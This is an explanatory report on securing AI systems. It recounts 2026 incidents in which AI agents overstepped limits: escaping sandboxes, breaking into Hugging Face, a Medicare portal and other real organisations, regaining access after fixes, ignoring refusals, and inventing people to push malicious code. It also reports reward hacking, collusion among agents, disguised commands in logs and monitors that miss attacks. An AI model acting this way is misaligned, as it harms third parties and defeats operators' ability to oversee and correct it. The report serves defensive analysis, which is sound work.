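Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as addresses and file signatures, that would let outsiders check the account. Anthropic itself acknowledged that the model had sometimes falsely claimed to have working passwords, and that the operators had to verify its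 results.

The percentage is also hard to interpret. An agent that tries 900 passwords while a person makes 100 decisions has done 90% of the steps, but the person may have chosen the targets, built the system and decided which stolen data to keep. Both sides could accept the same logs and still disagree about how autonomous the campaign was. Kovalsky attributes the campaign's speed to an agent that "was already authorized to reach most of what it needed", which seems to describe a hijacked company agent. The attackers ran their own agent, which by Anthropic's account had to find and steal the credentials it used.

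The events of 2026 have made the dispute less important. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a free program, released in July for authorised security testing, that turns a plain-language goal into commands and then needs little human help. Criminals were using it by August. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, exposed more than 2,250 further organisations. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies continued to circulate.

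ARTEX has no built-in model, so its users connect one from a commercial provider or run an open one. The FBI found that they mostly chose inexpensive DeepSeek models, which showed no noticeable restrictions when the request mentioned penetration testing. If one developer's model had refused such requests more reliably, these attackers would mostly have switched to another developer's model.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about such programs, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, on 30 November 2026. It says that CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal and local government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and that the programs use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as before, but faster and against more organisations. CISA therefore recommends conventional defences: taking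 systems off the public internet where possible, installing security updates promptly, using login methods that resist phishing, restricting permissions, and dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely. The FBI announced a six-step defence programme, Countershift, shortly afterwards, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026).

The speed and scale of agents still change who is at risk. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, who argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automatic scans. Many firms were protected in practice by being too small to bother with, although this was never a security measure. An agent can take the time to study a small firm's forgotten website or the history of its code.

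The programs generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, and the FBI records cases in which security software on the victims' machines blocked attempts to move further in. Detection is therefore feasible, but the response may come too late. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down a production system takes an hour. CISA recommends naming in advance the people who may carry out containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested, so that human judgement is exercised before an attack. A mail agent's approval button instead requires a decision at the moment of action. An employee can delay a reply to a supplier by ten minutes to make that decision, but a security team may not have that long during an attack.

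## Security incidents that agents cause without an outside attacker

An agent can cause a security breach even when no hostile email arrives. Suppose the employee asks the mail agent how much the firm paid Harlow Ltd last year, and the figures are in a finance folder that the agent's account can't open. The software records the refusal and calls the model again. The model could tell the employee that it lacks access. Or it could request a search of old mail, find a message in which a colleague shared the finance team's password, and request a login with it. The employee would then get the right figure, but the agent would have used someone else's password to open a folder that its own account couldn't.

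The spam filter and the summarising assistant can't cause this kind of breach, because neither can log in anywhere. An agent can respond to a refusal as it would to any other result, by trying a different step, so it can find another route when a file is locked just as it can when a file is missing.

### Four causes

Such incidents have four main causes, which leave different traces in the agent's record.

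| Cause | Example with the mail agent | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured environment | An administrator meant to close the finance folder to the agent but left it open | An ordinary request that the software allowed |
| Ambiguous instruction | The employee says "find whatever you need", and the agent reads a colleague's mailbox | An assumption that the mailbox is in scope, or nothing on the subject |
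| Goal pursued by forbidden means | The agent uses the shared password, which company policy prohibits but the system prompt doesn't mention | Steps that all serve the task, with no mention of a rule |
| Deliberate disregard of a known limit | The system prompt prohibits using other people's passwords, the model's reasoning mentions this, and the agent logs in anyway | The rule, an acknowledgement of it, and then the breach |

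"Deliberate" here describes what is in the record and implies nothing about what a model experiences. A clearer instruction might have prevented the third breach, but the agent in the fourth already had a clear instruction.

*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name fits the third cause best, since a genie in a story grants the wish by means the person would never have accepted. Real incidents usually combine several causes.

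### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some agents got online through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

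According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI started a separate investigation after an alert about activity inside its own network. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

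OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had used a different flaw to get back online.

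Impossible tasks and training both contributed to the behaviour. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which had no valid solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also found that the research model had sometimes earned a reward in training after getting around a restriction, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well in a way the developer didn't intend.

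OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. The report gives examples of agents that recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway, which fits the fourth cause.

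The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were searching for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even if that is right, Hugging Face still had to deal with an intruder in its production systems.

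The reports also seem to disagree about whether the agents tampered with their logs. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale disguised commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. A company investigating its own agent needs to know which account is right, because the log may be its main evidence.

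The outside investigators had limited scope. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, excluded its own investigation and planned fixes, and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that would also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and accepts that these could take months.

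### Anthropic's two explanations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company's models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations in six of those runs. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to it. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time of publication, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

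In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model broke into a company's web application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

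In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had treated the real internet as part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

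Anthropic tested the first explanation by restarting the models partway through the recorded runs with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the network was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This suggests that it hadn't attacked only because its surroundings seemed simulated. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated it as covered by the test. It went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Ambiguous instructions therefore largely explain the Opus 4.7 case, but the Mythos 5 case is harder to explain that way.

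The research model looked worse under the same method. It continued the attack in most of its reruns, so Anthropic thinks the model's original decision to stop may have been luck.

It remains unclear whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal state. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity found only weak evidence that they didn't. Anthropic has given METR access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

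The evidence about other developers is thinner. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a cyber test in May 2026. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's January incident was earlier.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, developers had told the agents to hack something. In Australia, by contrast, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when it broke into a website on 18 June 2026. The site published statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

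A Medicare web portal refused an OpenAI agent some of the information it requested, and the agent found a way around the block. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Australia's Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that three other government sites might have been involved, but Marles said the agent's activity there appeared normal.

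OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its models' past behaviour, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. It notified the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days after discovering the breach and 84 days after it happened, by writing to a public mailbox for reporting vulnerabilities. The government hadn't detected the intrusion itself, and Albanese said the investigation would also look into why. By the start of December, emails and texts had revealed delays on the government's side as well, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

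When TechRadar reported the case, the public still didn't know how the agent got in or what files it had written to an internal server. Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", but without the agent's reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether it treated the refusal as a prohibition or as a technical problem. The remark suggests that the agent deliberately disregarded a known limit. However, websites also refuse requests because of faults, expired sessions or heavy traffic, and an agent that gave up at every error message would be of little use.

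### What the UK tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in one of its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents running on seven models tried to break into simulated networks in 122 runs. AISI had given them live internet access to download tools and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

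| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

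The test instructions were partly to blame. They named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but according to OpenAI's own account, they didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that no permitted solution existed. But agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had all the information they needed to solve the task properly.

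Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of runs with Mythos 5 and 3% of runs with Sol, but these percentages are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs weren't independent. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5, and some agents reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online.

Outside testers have also seen such behaviour in simulation. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's safety document for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, describes independent tests in which the model attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on open-source maintainers and created fake identities. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Astra sometimes asked for permission, then continued without human approval.

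OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Both findings can be true, since a model can behave better than its predecessor in these tasks and still attempt an attack in another kind of test.

### From test results to ordinary use

In AISI's tests, 8% of runs included an unsanctioned action against a real target. Of the runs that Anthropic first reviewed, about 0.004% included a break-in. The first rate is roughly 1,900 times the second, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. Anthropic counted every run in which the model could have reached the internet, whereas AISI had deliberately opened access and set a hard task. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a firm's mail agent would use someone else's password.

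Safeguards also make a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product could reduce agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its original level. A rate of 20%, for example, would fall below 0.2%. But these are the developer's own results, from the kind of test that had gone wrong.

The tests may also miss risks that arise in ordinary work. A company's agent often starts with real credentials and access to colleagues' mail, so it may not need any hacking skill to exceed its authority. The Medicare agent was part of an internal OpenAI evaluation, but any health economist might set the same task. The case provides better evidence than the cyber tests do that an innocent request can lead to a break-in, although a single case can't show how often that happens.

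### A containment failure or an untrusted insider

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI would be familiar to any security team. Many workloads shared a credential, an internal service had exploitable flaws, and staff saw warnings without stopping the tests. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these gaps in monitoring and governance. Anthropic's incidents fit this reading even better, since the company thinks none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. On this view, the solution is better containment, and it matters little that the contained system was an AI.

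Others argue that organisations should treat an agent as an untrusted insider, someone who has legitimate access but may exceed it. OpenAI now plans separately for people who misuse its most capable model and for unauthorised actions by the model itself. One of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" in a piece written in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence.

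OpenAI's attempted fix supports the second reading. The company closed the routes it knew about, and within days its agents had found another. An ordinary configuration error doesn't change until someone fixes it, but these agents kept searching for new ways out. Containment also offers little help with the Medicare case, because an agent that researches public statistics needs internet access.

Unlike a dishonest employee, an agent needs no grudge or hope of profit to cause harm, and the threat of dismissal or prosecution won't deter it. A company can also rerun an agent from the same moment with different evidence, as Anthropic did, which would be impossible with a person. But thousands of agents can run on the same model and share its faults, whereas a dishonest employee usually has few accomplices.

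Monitoring an agent's written reasoning is another imperfect safeguard. Anthropic tested new monitors that examine this text after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also classified everything as simulated, based on the model's argument. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour.

Containment failures made most of the 2026 incidents possible. But the comparison with an insider is more useful for an agent that has to use live systems, as long as nobody takes it as evidence of malice. The firm should work out what the mail agent could do with its access if it ignored its instructions, and grant access on that basis.

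### Responding to a rogue agent

In October 2026 NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) listed ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue AI agents. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The work grew out of the US government's AI Action Plan. According to a May presentation by Raunak and Cihon (2026) of NIST, the plan directed NIST to help make AI part of the standards and practices that incident-response teams already use.

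Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents, although the word "rogue" may suggest an agent with aims of its own. A response team that looks only for sabotage could therefore miss an incident caused by an agent pursuing its assigned task.

Practices organised in these stages assume that prevention will sometimes fail and that someone will notice when it does. The second assumption is weaker. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the Australian government and the two organisations that Anthropic first reached didn't. OpenAI's staff noticed early signs and underestimated them. An agent's operator has its full record and may be the only party able to recognise what happened, so victims depend on the operator to tell them. Voluntary practices don't oblige the operator to do so promptly, or at all.

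Stopping the agent may not end the incident either. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. If the mail agent had logged in with the finance team's password, the firm would need to shut the agent down, change the password and delete any copy of the password from the agent's memory.

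## How the category changes the choice of security measures

The firm has a limited budget for protecting its spam filter, summarising assistant and mail agent. As a starting point, it can use the schemes that several public bodies have published for sorting AI systems or the attacks on them. These schemes differ in how many kinds of AI they list, and some don't divide systems by kind.

### How published schemes divide AI systems

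Vassilev and colleagues' classification of attacks, which NIST published in March 2025, has two classes, predictive and generative AI, and covers agents under generative AI. NIST's work on security measures divides the same systems more finely and treats agents separately. The difference makes sense because a hidden instruction in an email works in much the same way on an assistant and an agent, but limiting the damage takes different measures.

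NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile is organized by the jobs of a security team, such as protecting systems, detecting attacks and recovering from them, rather than by category of AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the profile deliberately avoids a narrow definition of AI and applies the same structure to language models, predictive analytics, recommendation engines and agents.

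OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes one top ten for applications built on language models and another for agentic applications. MITRE, a US research organisation, instead puts attacks on every kind of AI into a single matrix called ATLAS, with columns for the attacker's goal at each stage.

The duties in the EU's AI Act depend mostly on what a system is for, with separate rules for general-purpose models. Software that screens job applicants, for example, is normally high-risk whether it contains a scorecard or a language model. The Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, and its examples of outputs (predictions, content, recommendations and decisions) closely resemble the three categories, but the duties are not based on that list.

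The Five Eyes guidance, in the edition from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, deals with agents and sorts their risks into five groups:

- Privilege: the agent can open or change more than its task requires.
- Design and configuration: for example, the software checks the agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour: the agent reaches its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
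- Structure: a fault in one agent or tool spreads to others that rely on it.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which component caused a wrong payment.

The mail agent ends up in a different place in each scheme.

| Scheme | What it divides | Where the mail agent belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacks, by class of AI | Under generative AI |
| NIST's control overlays | Security measures, by use case | In a use case for single agents |
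| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | The work of a security team | With every other AI system |
| OWASP | Common risks, in separate lists | In the agentic list, with the language-model list for its model |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, by the attacker's aim | In the same matrix as every other AI system |
| EU AI Act | Legal duties, mainly by purpose | Wherever the firm's use of it falls |
| Five Eyes guidance | Risks of agents | Potentially in all five groups |

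The Five Eyes agencies warn that OWASP's language-model list and ATLAS focus on language-model weaknesses and may not cover attacks unique to agents. Their reading list also includes OWASP's newer agentic list, which may cover some of those attacks.

### How NIST's overlays work

NIST's control overlays are the most direct attempt to match security measures to these categories. A control is a specific security measure, such as logging or a limit on access. NIST has a large catalogue of controls for information systems in general, SP 800-53. It also has baselines, which are standard selections from that catalogue for systems of low, moderate or high importance. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular technology. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance.

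The January 2026 outline from NIST gives the method in three steps:

1. Match each attack in the classification by Vassilev and colleagues with controls in the catalogue that address it.
2. Mark the controls that an organisation should already have, on the assumption that it has put the moderate baseline in place.
3. Adapt the selected controls to the particular use of AI.

Least privilege is an example of what the third step adds. It is already in the moderate baseline, so the firm should be applying it to employees. The outline also applies it to software, and suggests giving the training process, the running model and any monitoring program separate identities. The program that retrains the spam filter could then read labelled mail and save a new model, but anyone who stole its credentials couldn't use them to open the payroll.

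The outline works through 11 controls as examples, five of which are in the moderate baseline. NIST adds explanation to each, and for one it also suggests how often to carry out a check, but it doesn't change the wording of any requirement. The outline lists several dozen more controls for possible inclusion, including differential privacy and restricting inputs to trusted sources.

An organisation can use several overlays together. The firm would probably apply the predictive overlay to the filter, the generative one to the assistant, and both the generative and agentic ones to the mail agent. The overlays are not compulsory, and NIST describes them as a starting point that organisations can use as much or as little as they like.

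The firm can't do any of it yet. NIST plans five volumes, in this order: an overview, predictive AI, generative AI, controls for AI developers, and agents, both single-agent and multi-agent systems. After announcing the project in August 2025, NIST aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project's page, as updated on 20 October 2026, still listed nothing later than the outline. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The order makes sense for building up a method, since predictive AI has the longest record of research, but agents, which were behind most of the incidents of 2026, come last.

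The October update also renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), to comply with the executive order of 29 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the order applies to official communications and non-statutory documents. The overlays still cover the same systems. NIST's new term "predictive SI" therefore includes ordinary spam filters, although researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. NIST didn't alter anything it had already published, so anyone looking for its guidance has to search under both names.

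### The case for sorting by category

A firm could reasonably ask why it should care whether a product is predictive, generative or agentic when it could just look for the product's weaknesses. The case for starting with the category has three premises:

1. The inputs that a system trusts determine how someone can attack it.
2. What its output can do without review determines how much harm an attack can cause.
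3. Predictive, generative and agentic systems differ in both respects.

All three premises need some qualification. If they were true as stated, the firm could roughly predict from the category alone which attacks to expect and how bad they could be.

The first premise is too simple, because the same email affects the firm's three systems differently. The toy filter only uses the words in a sentence to raise or lower a score, while a language model can also treat the sentence as an instruction. An attack therefore depends on both the input and how the model processes it. The premise also doesn't cover some cases. The thieves in the Salesloft Drift case used stolen access tokens and didn't need to put anything into a model. Someone who copies a model through queries doesn't need the system to trust anything. No attacker directed the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. The premise works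 best for evasion, poisoning and prompt injection, which are a large part of what AI adds to a firm's existing security problems.

In one scenario in the Five Eyes guidance, an agent that installs security updates can write to almost any part of the system. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even when the request comes from someone outside the IT team. Without write access to the logs, the agent couldn't have deleted them.

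The UK's NCSC takes a similar approach to using AI for defence. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for finding the lowest-risk actions to automate, which often advise a person rather than affect a system directly. But Dave Chismon of the NCSC says more research is needed on how to prove that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk.

Human review of output offers no protection when the reviewer is the one misusing the system, as when a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to get malware. The second premise covers only harm to the people who run or rely on a system, so a provider worried about misuse has to check what the output contains.

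The third premise is the weakest. In NIST's maintenance example, a predictive model's output leads to a repair order with no one in between. A spam filter also moves messages to the junk folder without anyone approving each one. A generative assistant, however, may only show text to an employee. Sorting some examples by the first two premises groups them differently from the three categories.

| | A person sees the output first | The output takes effect without review |
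|---|---|---|
| Text in the input can't act as an instruction | Pump model that advises an engineer | Spam filter; fraud model that freezes accounts |
| Text in the input can act as an instruction | Assistant that displays plain-text summaries | Mail agent; language model used as a spam filter |

The rows mostly separate older predictive models from systems built on language models, but predictive systems appear in both columns, and one appears in the bottom row.

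The category is a better guide to the range of things that can go wrong. The spam filter can only send a message to the inbox or to junk, and the fraud model can only freeze an account or leave it alone, so the firm can list the possible effects and estimate the harm from each before switching either system on. Nobody could write such a list for the mail agent, which can send any text to any address and attach any file it can open. But a system with few possible effects can still do harm. A supplier whose account is frozen on the day wages are due may suffer more than one who gets a muddled email.

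The category usually indicates whether text can work as an instruction and whether the firm can list the possible effects in advance, but it indicates little about how severe those effects are. It is still useful as a first sort because a buyer can often learn it from a product description, long before anyone has listed the system's permissions. The buyer can then catch most of the errors by asking whether a language model reads anything that strangers can write, as it does when used as a spam filter, and whether software acts on the output before a person does, as can happen with a fraud model.

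### Whether permissions are a better guide

One objection is that the firm should skip the category and directly assess what each system is allowed to do, what data it can reach and who can send it material. The Five Eyes agencies lean this way, writing in their guidance that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. Willison's lethal trifecta is also defined by access and exposure, not by the type of model.

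Suppose a bank has a research agent that searches the public web and can't reach any private data, and a fraud model that can freeze any customer's account. The fraud model should probably get attention first because of what it has permission to do. A manager who assumes that agents are the dangerous kind of AI will spend the budget on the research agent instead.

Suppose the bank has two systems with the same permissions, each able to block payments to a supplier. One is a predictive fraud model and the other is an agent that reads correspondence. To get an honest supplier blocked, an attacker could send the fraud model a series of transactions that resemble fraud, or corrupt the labels on past cases. To get the agent to do the same, the attacker could send an email claiming that the supplier's account has been hacked. The two systems therefore need different tests, which the bank could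 work out from their categories but not from their permissions.

Permissions also limit a capable agent less reliably than they limit a predictive model. If the spam filter's software can only move messages between two folders, a wrong score can only put a message in the wrong folder. For anything else to happen, someone would have to exploit an ordinary software flaw. An agent may look for a way past its limits by itself, as the one at the Medicare portal did. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that guidance published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026 tells organisations to design controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

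The objection is right that a system's authority, data and exposure are better than its category for deciding how much protection it needs. The category is more useful for choosing the kind of protection. If the firm had time for only one exercise, it should probably list its systems' permissions, because cutting the unnecessary ones limits the damage even from attacks that nobody has thought of.

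### Whether ordinary security is enough

Another objection, which the Five Eyes agencies largely share, is that none of this needs a new approach. The agencies argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, since they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks, and that organisations should handle AI security within their established frameworks. In earlier guidance on agents, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC tells organisations to start small and "apply existing cyber hygiene and governance from the start".

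Much of the work of securing AI is conventional security work. CISA's advice on attackers who use agents consists of conventional defences. NIST's overlays draw on a catalogue of controls that predates ChatGPT, and none of the 11 worked examples needed a change to the requirement itself. Many of the failures behind the Hugging Face intrusion were also conventional. A separate AI security team might miss problems that involve both AI and conventional security, such as an injected email that leads to the theft of an ordinary password.

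But the agencies' documents also list things that existing practice doesn't cover. The Five Eyes guidance says that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, that security tools for agents have gaps, and that current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent "nearly impossible". It recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for dangerous interactions between components that each work as designed. Checking the components one at a time would miss these interactions. The method is established, so recommending it fits the agencies' general position, but few firms would already be using it on ordinary systems such as email.

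Incident response has similar gaps. A NIST report on its May 2026 workshop, quoted by MeriTalk, warns that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. NIST is considering adding a second part to its standard guidance to cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The October guidance from the three US agencies defines a new kind of event, a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a computer system or its information, a control incident originates in the AI system itself.

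The guidance does not count an agent's action as "uninstructed" if a prompt injection caused it, because an adversary directed the action. A mail agent that sends out the supplier list because of a hidden line in an email is therefore part of an ordinary attack. A mail agent that uses the finance team's password, without being told to, to answer an employee's question has caused a control incident. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but the distinction is useful to any firm because only the first case involves an attacker whom someone has to find.

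A statement by Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, includes both sides of this disagreement. Responding to incidents in tests of AI models, he said that established security fundamentals were essential but that relying on detection after the fact wouldn't be enough (NCSC).

The firm can keep its existing framework but needs to apply it differently to each system. For the spam filter, least privilege largely means limiting who can change the threshold and the training data. For the mail agent, it means limiting which folders the agent can open and whom it can write to. The software can safely check the filter's permissions once, at startup, because the filter never requests access to anything new. The Five Eyes guidance recommends checking an agent's permissions at every request, and gives the example of a customer-support agent whose software kept relying on old approvals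 after an attacker had compromised one of its components.

### The NCSC's advice on agents

On 20 August 2026, the NCSC published interim advice on running agents, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unsanctioned actions. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy, and formal guidance will eventually replace it (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

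According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and how much risk they will accept, before they choose controls. It distinguishes agents whose actions a person approves in advance, agents that a person watches and can interrupt, and agents that run with no human review. The firm might require approval for the mail agent's payments, have someone watch its replies to known suppliers, and let it file newsletters without review.

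The Five Eyes guidance is stricter and says that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can open a list of suppliers' bank details would not meet that condition. The firm would have to remove the agent's access to the list or knowingly go against the advice. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs to exist at all.

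The NCSC wants agents to run in sandboxes, with network access denied unless the organisation has specifically allowed it. It sets out four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no external access with a locally hosted model. The mail agent can't run at the strictest level, because it has to write to people outside the firm. A list of approved addresses would cover existing suppliers but block a reply to a new one. For cases like this, the NCSC suggests a proxy, a program that all the agent's traffic has to pass through. The proxy can hold anything outside the agreed limits until a person approves it.

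A proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. The agent requests that a message be sent, and the proxy adds the credentials before forwarding it. Injected text can't get the model to reveal the credentials because the model never has them. In assessing the damage an agent could do, the NCSC counts every credential the agent can use, including any session where someone has already logged in. It recommends giving each agent its own identity and making its credentials expire as soon as is practical.

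The NCSC's advice also covers instructions to the model, but it warns against relying on them. One reason is that software often shortens the record of a long task to fit the model's context, which can remove an important rule. For example, a system prompt's ban on sending the supplier list might be lost partway through the task. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions, but a rule in the proxy would be safer because it doesn't depend on what is in the context.

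Some of the recommendations respond to problems that the year's incidents exposed. Hugging Face could see that it had an intruder but couldn't tell who was operating it. The NCSC encourages organisations to help outsiders identify their agents' traffic, for example by using internet addresses that anyone can trace to the operator. It also suggests running new agents during office hours at first, when people are around to notice problems. Organisations should always be able to "pull the plug", which may require cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program.

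This advice is expert judgement about a new technology, and the NCSC expects good practice to change as evidence builds up. Neither account of the advice includes measurements of how much the recommended controls reduce harm. Most of the controls are old ideas that have worked well elsewhere, so it is reasonable to use them now.

### The three systems compared

The hostile invoice email gives the firm something concrete to plan around.

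| System | Entry point | Worst outcome | Main controls | Test to run | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Words and links in the email; training data, if the filter keeps learning | Hostile mail reaches the inbox, or the firm's own mail goes to junk | Checks on new training examples; few people able to change the threshold | Reword known spam until it gets through; retrain a copy on padded spam and measure its accuracy | Restore an earlier model; search the junk folder for lost mail |
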